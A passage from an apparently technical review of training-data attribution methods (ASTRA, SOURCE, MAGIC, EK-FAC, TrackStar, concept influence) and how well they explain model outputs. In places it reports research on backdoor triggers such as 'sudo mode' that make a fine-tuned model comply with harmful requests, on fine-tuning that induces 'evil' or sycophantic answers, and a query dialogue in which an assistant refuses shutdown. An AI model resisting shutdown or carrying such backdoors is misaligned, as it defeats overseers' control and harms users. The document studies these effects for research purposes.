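where τ(z, q) is the method's score for example z. They then average this correlation over many queries. The output can be the loss or another measure, such as how strongly a classifier favours the correct class.

A method can have a high LDS even when most of its scores for single examples are wrong. Suppose six training examples have true effects of 10, 5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 on a query's output, and that these effects add up. A method gets the first two right but gives the other four the wrong sign. Its LDS over all 20 subsets of three examples is 0.86, because the order of the subsets depends almost entirely on which of the first two examples they contain. The rank correlation for the six single effects is only 0.43.

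The largest scores can be wrong too. Suppose a model outputs 1 if its training data include at least one of two identical examples, and 0 otherwise. As in the earlier case of duplicates, both leave-one-out effects are zero. A method that incorrectly gives each copy a score of 0.5 would have an LDS of about 0.82 on random halves of a large dataset, while the correct scores of zero couldn't predict any of the differences between subsets.

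The LDS does give some information, in aggregate, about the effects of single training examples. Suppose that effects add up, the measurements contain no noise, and the test covers enough subsets. Then the LDS computed with Pearson instead of rank correlation equals the Pearson correlation between the estimated and true single effects. A value of 0.5 would mean that the scores account for about a quarter of the variation in single effects.

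### Correcting EK-FAC's errors

Wang and colleagues tested how much EK-FAC's simplifications matter. Their method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer and corrects it by repeating

r ← r + αP⁻¹(v − Gr),

where v is the query's gradient, G is the damped Gauss-Newton matrix (estimated from a small batch at each step), P is EK-FAC's approximation of G, and α is a step size. Without P⁻¹, this is essentially LiSSA.

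In the earlier one-dimensional case, with v = 1 and G = 0.01, LiSSA slowly approaches 100. If EK-FAC estimates the curvature as 0.008, then ASTRA with α = 1, starting from zero, produces 125, 93.75, 101.6 and so on. The first value is EK-FAC's answer, and the later steps remove its error. Wang and colleagues used smaller steps in their experiments, and ASTRA usually converged within 200 iterations, far fewer than LiSSA often needs. ASTRA must repeat these iterations for every query.

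The tests of ASTRA used small fully connected networks, GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,656 text sequences, and ResNet-9, a convolutional network, trained on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images. Each task required training on 100 random halves of the data with 10 to 100 seeds per half, for a total of up to 10,000 training runs per task.

On many tasks, ASTRA's LDS was around 0.5 with a single model, and averaging scores over several models often raised it to 0.6. On ResNet-9, averaged ASTRA scores had an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC, though averaging may account for part of that difference. The gain was largest on this network, as we would expect if EK-FAC's extra assumptions about convolutions were a major source of error.

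The tiny solver errors in the earlier PBRF study don't contradict this, because that study used LiSSA and not EK-FAC.

On some tasks, ASTRA helped less until the scores were averaged over several models. Averaging raised the LDS a lot on FashionMNIST, and Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness in training was the main obstacle there. Improving the inverse for a single model cannot remove that randomness.

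They also found that keeping only the sharply curved directions lowered the LDS considerably on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Researchers sometimes discard the flatter directions to avoid negative curvature or to compress gradients, and this result is a reason to be wary of doing so. It also explains why stopping LiSSA early is harmful. Stopping after J iterations has about the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping, so 1,000 iterations at α = 0.01 add 0.1. That would cut the influence in a direction with a curvature of 0.001 to about a hundredth of its value.

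### SOURCE

ASTRA computes the influence formula more accurately, but the formula still describes only the neighbourhood of the final parameters. Unrolling applies the recursion for δₜ over the whole training run, so it needs the parameters from every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, which approximates unrolling using only a few checkpoints.

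SOURCE divides the run into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Consider a direction with curvature σ and a segment of K steps at learning rate η. If g is the size of the example's average gradient in that direction, the segment contributes

g (1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

to its influence, apart from the sign and a division by the number of training examples. Each later segment then shrinks this contribution by its own factor of e^(−ηKσ).

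In the example of the mean, g was 6, the curvature was 1 and the learning rate was 0.1. For a segment of ten steps, SOURCE gives 6 × (1 − e⁻¹) = 3.79, while the full recursion gives 3.91. As the segment gets longer, the SOURCE value approaches 6, the value the influence function gives. In a nearly flat direction, the contribution is about ηKg, the same as in TracIn. SOURCE therefore acts like an influence function where the loss curves sharply and like TracIn where the loss is nearly flat.

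Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints. Since SOURCE needs EK-FAC's matrices for every segment, it takes several times as much computation as EK-FAC, but all queries can share the result. SOURCE also handles models trained in stages. An ordinary influence function assumes that the final parameters are optimal for the data from every stage, which is unlikely for examples that the model saw only in the first stage. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining without groups of examples better than earlier methods did, especially when training was unfinished or had multiple stages. ASTRA improved the results of both SOURCE and influence functions, which suggests that the inverse and the treatment of training are separate sources of error.

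### MAGIC

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix every random choice in a training run and compute the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to each training example's weight in that run.

The method works backwards from the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters. At each training step, it computes how changing the weight of each example in that batch would have affected the query's loss, then carries the gradient back one more step. An example's score is the sum of its contributions from all the steps. A backward pass scores all the training examples at once for a single query, whereas a forward recursion follows a single training example but can serve any number of queries.

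Storing the parameters from all T training steps would take too much memory, so MAGIC stores those from about log T steps and recomputes the rest. This takes on the order of T log T training steps in theory and three to five times the original training time in practice. One query on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on one GPU. EK-FAC was 20 to 100 times slower for that query because of its preparatory work, but that work hardly grows with more queries. MAGIC repeats its computation for each query, so a hundred queries would take as long as 300 to 500 training runs.

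| Method | What it stores | Shared by all queries | Repeated for each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | One checkpoint and small matrices for each layer | Curvature statistics and eigenvectors | Dot products with training gradients |
| ASTRA | Same as EK-FAC | Same as EK-FAC | A few hundred iterations, then dot products |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, with matrices for each segment | EK-FAC's preparation for each segment | Dot products with gradients from each segment |
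| MAGIC | About log T states from training | Only the original training run | Three to five times the original training |

MAGIC's scores are much higher than those of the influence estimates that Ilyas and Engstrom compared it with. Their other baseline was TRAK, which replaces the network with a linear approximation and compresses its gradients. The table puts their results next to those of Wang and colleagues:

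| Test | Data removed | Earlier methods (LDS) | New method (LDS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-9 on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images | Half | 0.25 (EK-FAC) | 0.6 (ASTRA, averaged) |
| Ilyas and Engstrom, ResNet-9 on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 1% | 0.25 (best of EK-FAC and TRAK) | 0.96 (MAGIC) |
| Ilyas and Engstrom, Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions | 1% | No better than chance | 0.97 (MAGIC) |

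We can't compare 0.6 with 0.96, because the tests measure different things. Wang and colleagues predicted the average output over many seeds after removing half the data, while Ilyas and Engstrom predicted what one particular run would have produced without a random 1% of the data. EK-FAC is at a disadvantage in the second test because it has no information about that run's random choices. MAGIC's score also fell as the share of removed data rose towards 20%.

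Still, 0.96 is strong evidence. With only 1% of the data missing, the effects of removing images are probably close to additive, so most of the larger single-image scores should be accurate for that run.

The result depends on training being smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom often had to adjust the network or the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

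### A test on single examples

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested unrolling on single examples directly. They left one training example out of one update, replayed the rest of the run unchanged, and measured how the loss on each query differed. They did this for 200 random training examples on MNIST and 50 on each language model.

They found that a large part of the error came from using the wrong optimiser in the formula. The usual recursion assumes stochastic gradient descent, but most modern models train with AdamW, a version of Adam. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and squared gradients, so an example goes on affecting updates after its own step. Deng and colleagues derived a recursion that tracks these averages, which takes about three times as much memory and computation. These are some of their Spearman correlations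 with the measured effects:

| Network and data | Learning rate | Recursion for gradient descent | Recursion for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
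| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW recursion was better in every case, but its scores on MNIST were still poor at a learning rate of 0.001, which is ordinary for AdamW, and each of these runs had fewer than 100 updates. The estimates were much better at 0.00001, but AdamW moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the MNIST networks had probably barely begun to learn.

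Accuracy also depended on how much training followed the removal. For examples seen near the end of the run, the correlation within a batch was close to 1 at all three learning rates tested on MNIST. The correlation was lower for earlier examples, as the error accumulated over the remaining steps.

Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the first-order approximation, but some of the poor correlations could come from other shortcuts in their estimates. They approximate the Hessian crudely, with an average of gradients multiplied by their own transposes, and use the real labels instead of labels drawn from the model. For the language models, they also keep only a small random selection of parameters. They didn't test MAGIC, so their results don't show how well an exact derivative would have done.

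One proposed formula predicts the size of the error in each example's influence score without retraining. On MNIST, its rank correlation with the real error was between 0.83 and 0.89. The formula could help flag unreliable scores, but its value grows with the square of the example's estimated effect on the parameters, so it may partly reflect large effects, which naturally have large errors.

### When the exact derivative explodes

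*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch on an equal mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The queries were held-out problems that required an addition followed by a multiplication, an order that never appeared in training. A planned test of SOURCE reached a 24-hour limit while still processing the first segment.

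MAGIC failed on a full 30,518-step run of the smaller model. The sensitivity grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step back, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. Single-precision numbers can't exceed about 10³⁸, so 44.7% of the scores overflowed, and some of the others were as large as 10³⁰. More precise arithmetic would prevent the overflow, but a derivative that large can't predict a realistic change in the loss, because it only describes the effect of extremely small changes in the example's weight.

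Capping the sensitivity at each step made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each test used 12 subsets, too few to distinguish these values from zero. The capped scores are also no longer exact derivatives.

MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model, trained each for 100 more steps on new text, and tested MAGIC's scores by removing 1% of that text. The median LDS was 0.99 at three checkpoints and 0.86 at the fourth, where the model was just starting to solve the problems. They also tried a dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint on two stretches of the larger model's training, and its LDS was 0.21 and 0.13.

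The smaller model shows how easily this accuracy disappears:

| Blocks of text per step | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |

With 64 blocks per step, the LDS was 0.08, but smaller batches usually also meant more steps, and Lee and colleagues don't say whether batch size or the number of steps mattered more. The optimiser also mattered. Adam divides by the square root of a running average, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so the scores overflowed without a small constant under the root. A constant of 10⁻⁶ gave an LDS of 0.96, but with 10⁻⁴ the model never learned the arithmetic.

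MAGIC can still work after a few hundred steps. The ResNet-9 run that gave an LDS of 0.96 had 600 updates, but it used a network and settings chosen to make training smooth. How long training can run before the scores become unreliable seems to depend on the training recipe, so a good result with one recipe may not hold for another.

Lee and colleagues also compared the rankings of the same blocks across short training stretches that differed in batch size, optimiser or the constant under the root. The correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09. MAGIC's scores describe only one run, so these low correlations aren't necessarily an error. But they mean that the scores explain the short stretches and not necessarily the original model, which trained on different text with batches an eighth of the size.

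Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average score was near zero. But when Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples and trained for eight passes over the remaining data, the model solved none of the 200 held-out problems, compared with 148 after random removals. The examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them for the format as much as for the arithmetic. The near-zero average over 100 steps did not reflect how much the model depended on them in longer training.

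### What better computation leaves unsolved

Better estimators remove some failures. ASTRA corrects errors in EK-FAC's inverse, SOURCE and MAGIC don't require training to have converged, and the right recursion for AdamW improves single-example estimates in every setting tested. Poor results from a crude solver, or from a formula for the wrong optimiser, are therefore weak evidence against influence estimates in general.

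Even an exact derivative can miss the effect of removing an example. In the earlier model with parameters a and b, only the second example affects b. After 100 training steps with a learning rate of 0.1 on each example's loss, b is almost exactly 1. Without the second example, it would stay at 0. But the exact derivative predicts that removing the example would lower b by only about 0.0003. The prediction is this small because b would still get very close to 1 in 100 steps if the example had slightly less weight.

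Such cases may be rare in CIFAR-10, where most images contain much the same information as others, and this could be one reason MAGIC does so well there. They are more likely when a model has memorised a fact from one document, which is when someone would want to trace a prediction to its source. MAGIC would need a different kind of calculation to handle them, because the error comes from using a slope to predict the effect of removing an example completely.

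Even when influence is computed exactly, a ranking of training examples from one run may not hold for the next. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several runs multiplies the compute required, which already grows with each query. For a network trained over tens of thousands of steps, no one has yet shown that these methods can predict what one training example contributed to a prediction.

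## Are the top-ranked examples relevant to a language model's output?

Nobody can retrain a large language model thousands of times to find out what one text contributed, so researchers who use influence functions on these models often read the top-ranked texts and judge whether they are relevant to the output. This takes far less computation, but it tests whether a text is relevant, not whether it affected the output. If a model names Warsaw as the capital of Poland, a sentence stating that fact is relevant, yet removing it may change nothing because thousands of other sentences state it too. A text can also affect an output for reasons no reader would guess.

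### What influential passages share with a query

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, by Grosse, Bae and colleagues, applied EK-FAC to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The researchers checked their estimates against the PBRF rather than leave-one-out retraining, which required too much computation and poorly matched what influence functions approximate. They then searched millions of training passages for the most influential ones.

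One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. In the smallest model, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but were about Anglican bishops and Israeli coalition politics. In the largest model, the top passage was from a story in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Another query was a school arithmetic problem about selling clips. The smallest model's influential passages included one about a lawsuit over the clips that held up a lift, while those for the largest model were worked solutions to mathematical problems.

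Grosse and colleagues also took the ten most influential English passages for two queries and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of those queries. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size. Model size mattered less for simple factual queries. For these, the top 100 passages in all four models often contained the information needed to complete the sentence.

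No single passage had much influence. A score of 1 means adding one copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare. For the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the passage the paper shows scored 0.055, which means it would raise the probability by about 6%. Most of these outputs seem to depend on many passages, so even a perfectly accurate list of the ten most influential passages would leave out most of the explanation.

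We can't tell from the examples how often a top-ranked passage is relevant, because Grosse and colleagues filtered them. They noticed that passages whose influence came from only a few words often looked unrelated to the query, and left most of these out. They didn't know whether such passages were errors or real influences. The researchers applied the filter to every model, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between small and large models.

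"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" found that a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. With the order reversed, the influence fell to nearly zero, even though a reader would usually call both versions relevant.

### Negative results on fine-tuned models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) chose tasks where they knew in advance which training examples should rank highest. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. They tested two influence methods, LiSSA and a faster approximation called DataInf, along with a plain dot product of gradients. As a baseline, they compared the model's internal representations of the query and of each training example.

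In one test, they mixed 20 answers to harmful requests into a set of harmless instructions, and checked whether one of the 20 ranked first for each harmful output. In others, the top example had to express the same emotion as the query, use the same type of grammatical change or calculation, or contain the same backdoor trigger (a phrase such as "sudo mode" that makes the model comply with harmful requests). These are the success rates for Llama-2:

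| Test | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, half of the data | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful answers, 8% of the data | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions, 5 classes | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammatical changes, 10 classes | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, 10 classes | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
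| Backdoors, 1 trigger | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Backdoors, 5 triggers | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

When 8% of the examples are harmful, random guessing would succeed 8% of the time, so 0.1% is far worse than chance. Perhaps a few harmless examples with very large gradients ranked first for nearly every query. For a query about insider trading, both LiSSA and the dot product ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Later studies often scale every gradient to the same length so that such outliers don't dominate the rankings.

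Damping is one of three causes that Li and colleagues give for the failures. They argue that a fine-tuned model's Hessian has curvature in relatively few directions, so damping makes its inverse close to the identity matrix divided by λ. The influence function then becomes a dot product of gradients. LiSSA's results fit this account, since they were mostly close to the dot product's.

However, having few curved directions would not alone cause the problem. With cross-entropy loss, every training gradient lies entirely within the directions where the Gauss-Newton matrix has curvature, however few there are. The damped inverse acts like the identity on these gradients only if λ is much larger than the curvature in those directions. The result may therefore reflect the damping, or stopping LiSSA too early, more than influence functions in general.

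Li and colleagues also blame uncertain convergence, because the influence methods' accuracy rose and fell during fine-tuning while the baseline stayed accurate. A third cause, which they consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, and these may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmful answers moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 and raised the success rate of harmful requests by 91 percentage points. Fine-tuning on harmless examples moved the parameters just as far but raised the success rate by only 0.24 points.

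This last argument is unconvincing because distance doesn't measure the direction of the parameter change. The influence formula multiplies that change by the query's gradient, so two changes of equal length can have very different scores.

The harmful-data result still counts against the methods tested, because they mostly failed to rank the harmful answers first even though those answers, as a group, caused the behaviour. Harmful requests succeeded 90% of the time after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, but 0.48% of the time after fine-tuning on the harmless examples alone.

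The emotion test is weaker evidence because it assumes that sentences with the query's emotion matter most. Sentences with a different but easily confused emotion might teach the model more about the boundary between the two. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. On the emotion and grammar tasks, the baseline's selections produced better models.

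The baseline, representation similarity, is a good way to search for the likely source of a behaviour. But it doesn't show that the model learned the behaviour from that source, because the similarity could be just as high for a text the model never trained on.

### Searching for texts that state a fact

Relevance is easier to judge when the output states a fact, because a reader can check whether a text states the same fact. The usual baseline is BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

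Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed an influence method called TrackStar for this scale. It compresses the gradients of the query and of each training text to short vectors, g_q and g_z. The score, in the version that Sindlinger and colleagues describe, is

cos(Ĥ^(−1/2) g_q, Ĥ^(−1/2) g_z),

where Ĥ is a substitute for the Hessian, built from the average products of gradient entries. TrackStar mixes averages from the training texts and the queries to reduce the weight of directions that dominate the queries in general. The cosine compares only the directions of the two vectors and ignores their lengths.

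According to Sindlinger and colleagues, TrackStar did worse than BM25 at finding texts that state the fact in question. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues had already fine-tuned a language model on facts it didn't know in 2022, and BM25 also found the sources better than TracIn did. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Texts supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

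These results are a good reason to use BM25 to find a text that states a fact, but they are weaker evidence that the influence scores are wrong. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same texts for a model that had learned nothing from them. It also ignores word order, which determined whether a text had significant influence or almost none in Grosse and colleagues' experiments. To judge influence scores fairly, we need to know which texts the model learned from.

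### Filtering a property out of the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment to provide this information. It has three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and separate the training sentences that have it from the rest.
2. Train one model on all the sentences and another without the selected ones. Keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
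3. Compute influence scores on the first model and count how many of the ten top-ranked sentences have the property.

The researchers chose four grammatical patterns:

- Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars".
- Polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation or a question, as in "I'm not playing anymore".
- Questions such as "Which girls ran?", as opposed to "Which ran girls?".
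- Reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself".

The test for facts used multiple-choice statements linking two entities, such as a city and its country. A fact counted as learned only if the model preferred the correct answer in all three phrasings, and the test included only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences.

The models were GPT-2 types with up to 356 million parameters. The largest training set from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed texts, had 5.6 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). A further model for the fact tests trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Removing the selected sentences had these effects on the largest models:

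| Property | Queries | Accuracy with the sentences | Accuracy without them | Right only with them | Right only without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" quantifiers | 1,000 | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
| Polarity items | 100 | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| "Which" questions | 1,000 | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
| Reflexives | 1,000 | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
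| Facts, Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on the grammar tests. Models trained without the relevant sentences fell to about that level or below on every pattern except "there" quantifiers, so the removed sentences mattered. The filter for "there" quantifiers missed some examples, and the pattern was easy to learn.

Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million sentences with TrackStar, K-FAC and GradSim, a comparison of gradients without a Hessian. For each query, they ranked sentences by the influence on the correct version minus the influence on the incorrect one. The average share of the top ten that had the property was:

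| Pattern | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" quantifiers | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which" questions | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

TrackStar did best at retrieving relevant examples for facts. Even so, at most 35% of its top ten examples mentioned both entities in the fact for the model trained on Common Corpus, and at most 26% did for the model trained on Wikipedia.

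The percentages for grammar depend partly on how accurate the filters were. In a hand-checked sample, 62% of the sentences that the "which" filter selected had the pattern, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that had it. The percentages also depend on the test for whether a model had learned a pattern. When Sindlinger and colleagues adjusted this test for sentence length, K-FAC's figure rose to 46% for reflexives and fell to 28% for polarity items, though only eight polarity queries remained.

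BM25 scored 100% on reflexives and about as well as the best influence method on "which" questions, but did worse elsewhere. The perfect score isn't surprising, because the two sentences in each reflexive pair differ in the reflexive pronoun and the filter also found reflexives by matching words. On facts, the subtraction put BM25 at a disadvantage. If the pair is "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared word "Paris" cancels out, which leaves "France" as the search term. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

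Someone explaining a real output usually has no matching incorrect version to subtract. Omitting the subtraction makes little difference to the influence methods for "there" quantifiers, "which" questions and facts, but it lowers precision considerably for reflexives and polarity items. The figures above are therefore too optimistic for ordinary use.

Two methods can also have similar precision while ranking individual sentences quite differently. In a small comparison of ways to run K-FAC and EK-FAC, the approach that Grosse and colleagues had used ranked the relevant sentences with correlations of 0.20 to 0.75 to the other approaches' rankings, but its precision was never more than six points below the best.

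### The fact results are harder to interpret

Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they identified as mentioning both entities. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of them, unless that entity appeared in at least 30,000 sentences. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points. Of the 113 tested facts that the Common Corpus model had learned, 61 survived the removal. On Wikipedia, 398 of 659 survived.

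The sentences that state a fact were often not necessary for the model to get it right. One possible reason is that the filter missed some ways of naming an entity. Models can also answer from related facts or from general tendencies, such as preferring a common answer.

Some of the facts that the experiment attributes to the removed sentences may not have depended on them. On Common Corpus, the model trained without the sentences lost 52 facts but gained 30 others. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so perhaps about 30 of the 52 losses were also due to chance. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that some gains could have another cause, because a model trained without sentences about Warsaw is less likely to wrongly name it as the Czech capital. This kind of interference between facts could also cause losses. They used only one random seed and shuffled the two models'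 data separately, so the experiment can't distinguish chance from interference.

If a model didn't need the removed sentences, an accurate influence method might rightly rank others higher, so the reported 35% may understate how accurate the scores are. But the sampling made the task easier. For facts, the researchers added all the supporting sentences to a fixed sample of 5 million others. This made supporting sentences about 29 times as common as in the Common Corpus training data, and about 39 times as common as in Wikipedia. A search of either full corpus would probably put fewer of them in the top ten.

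### The rest of the top ten

Most of the other highly ranked sentences in the grammar tests had some connection to the pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", an influential sentence might resemble "The boy hurt his knee", where the pronoun refers to the subject but isn't reflexive. For polarity items, an influential sentence might contain a negation but no polarity item. These connections are plausible, but pronouns and negations are so common that many random sentences would also contain them.

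When the methods found the right pattern, they mostly retrieved sentences containing the same word as the query. In the largest model, 96% of the retrieved reflexive sentences contained the same reflexive as the query. For polarity items, 79% of the retrieved sentences contained the same item and another 17% contained a different one. So the lists provide little evidence that the model learned "himself" from examples of "themselves".

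For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the top ten from K-FAC on the Wikipedia model. These categories can overlap:

| Type of sentence | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| Mentions only one of the two entities | 66% |
| Mentions both entities | 19% |
| Has no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." | 22% |
| Expresses the relation with a different answer | 4% to 9% |
| Expresses the relation without either entity | 2% to 13% |

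Only about a fifth of the top-ranked sentences mention both entities, so at most that share could state the fact. A sentence can also mention both without stating the fact, as in "The train from Paris crossed France."

### Influence on a concept

Some irrelevant results may come from using the loss on a long answer as the query. This loss combines the losses on all the answer's words, so texts from which a model learned legal phrasing count alongside texts from which it learned to give violent advice. *Concept Influence*, by Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, replaces this loss with a measure of one concept.

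The method takes a direction v in the model's internal activations that represents a concept such as "evil". If a(x, θ) is the model's activation at some layer on input x, the strength of the concept is v · a(x, θ). The influence score of a training example z is then

∇(v · a(x, θ))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

With the formula written this way, a negative score means removing the example should weaken the concept. The rest of the calculation is unchanged.

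Kowal and colleagues tested this on datasets that make a model behave badly even on subjects far from those in the data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on bad medical advice, extreme opinions, insecure code or wrong arithmetic, each mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. Another language model rated how "evil" or sycophantic the fine-tuned models' answers were.

One fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training texts by topic to see which topics influenced the answer most. The leading topics included legal terms, tax relief and cooking for the ordinary influence function, and slavery, conspiracy theories and crime for the concept. The second list is easier to connect with violent advice, but the first may partly explain the answer's legal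 wording.

They also retrained models without the highest-ranked examples, which gives better evidence than a list of examples that look plausible. Removing these examples substantially reduced the bad behaviour, and concept scores generally worked better than ordinary influence scores. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples sometimes produced a model with a much higher evil score than training on all the data. For the insecure-code model, the score rose from about 1 to roughly 10 out of 100. Like the BERT removal test, these experiments tested large groups of examples, so they don't show that any single example has the right score.

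A much simpler method, which Kowal and colleagues call a vector filter, scores a text by how strongly it activates the concept. It needs no gradients and ran about 20 times faster than the influence methods. On a set of real assistant conversations, it gave the best overall results. Training on the 5% of the data it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on all of it, and reduced the evil score from about 2.3 to 0.8. But on the wrong arithmetic data, it sometimes completely failed to identify the harmful examples, and the influence methods were more reliable.

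### Error or unexpected cause?

The arithmetic result shows that a text can change a model's behaviour without looking relevant to it. Wrong sums don't look evil, but training on many of them made the model's answers worse in ways unrelated to arithmetic. A reader judging by subject matter would have dismissed these examples as irrelevant, and the vector filter sometimes missed them too.

The top-ranked example for insider trading was a harmless explanation of linear regression. Ranking it above all the harmful examples is almost certainly an error if the aim is to explain why the model complied, because harmless examples alone barely changed how often harmful requests succeeded. The explanation may still have taught the model something about the style of an answer.

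Among the top-ranked sentences that mention only one entity, some are probably errors and others real causes of the output. A sentence about France can make the word "France" more likely in many contexts, including after "Paris is in". This effect is real, although we wouldn't expect a model to learn the fact this way. Comparing the answers "France" and "Germany" doesn't remove the effect, since a sentence about France still favours "France". Changing the city would be a better control. A sentence that only makes "France" more likely should also do so after "Lagos is in", while one that teaches the model where Paris is should have a larger effect after "Paris is in".

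The high ranks of very short sentences such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." are more suspicious. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute them to scaling all gradients to the same length. Suppose one text's gradient has a component of 3 in the direction of the query's gradient and 4 at right angles to it, while another's has only a component of 1 in the query's direction. Their cosines with the query's gradient are 0.6 and 1, so the second text ranks higher, even though the first would have three times the influence without the scaling. Scaling stops texts with huge gradients from dominating, but it can also give a high rank to a text with little effect.

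Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much language models learn about grammar from indirect evidence. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus, and a model trained on the rest still learned the construction from related ones. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) found similar results for a range of other patterns. But when Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) added invented words to the training data, models learned patterns from direct examples but not from indirect ones. "The boy hurt his knee" might therefore help a model learn "himself", but its resemblance to the query isn't enough to show that it did.

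Retraining could settle whether high-ranking, indirectly related sentences affect the model's answers as a group. Researchers could remove the highest-ranking ones, retrain the model, and compare the result with removing equally many sentences that contain the same words but have low scores. If only the first removal harmed the model's answers, the high-ranking sentences would be real causes that readers didn't expect. Sindlinger and colleagues chose which sentences to remove by their content, not their influence scores, so their experiment doesn't answer this question. Until someone runs such a test, we can't tell from its score whether an odd text near the top of the list is an unexpected cause or a ranking error.

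## Why are influence scores still used to find mislabelled data?

Researchers use influence scores to decide which labels to check first, because a wrong label is easy to confirm. A person can look at a picture labelled "frog" and see that it doesn't show one. It is much harder to confirm that an odd text with a high score caused a prediction, because a person can't tell by reading it. Using the scores to find wrong labels often works even on networks where the same scores poorly predict the results of retraining.

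Two methods are common. The first ranks training examples by self-influence, the influence score of an example on its own loss, and needs only the trained model and its data. The second ranks them by their estimated harm to the model's performance on a trusted set, a small collection of examples whose labels someone has verified. With either method, a person then checks the highest-ranked examples, or a program deletes them.

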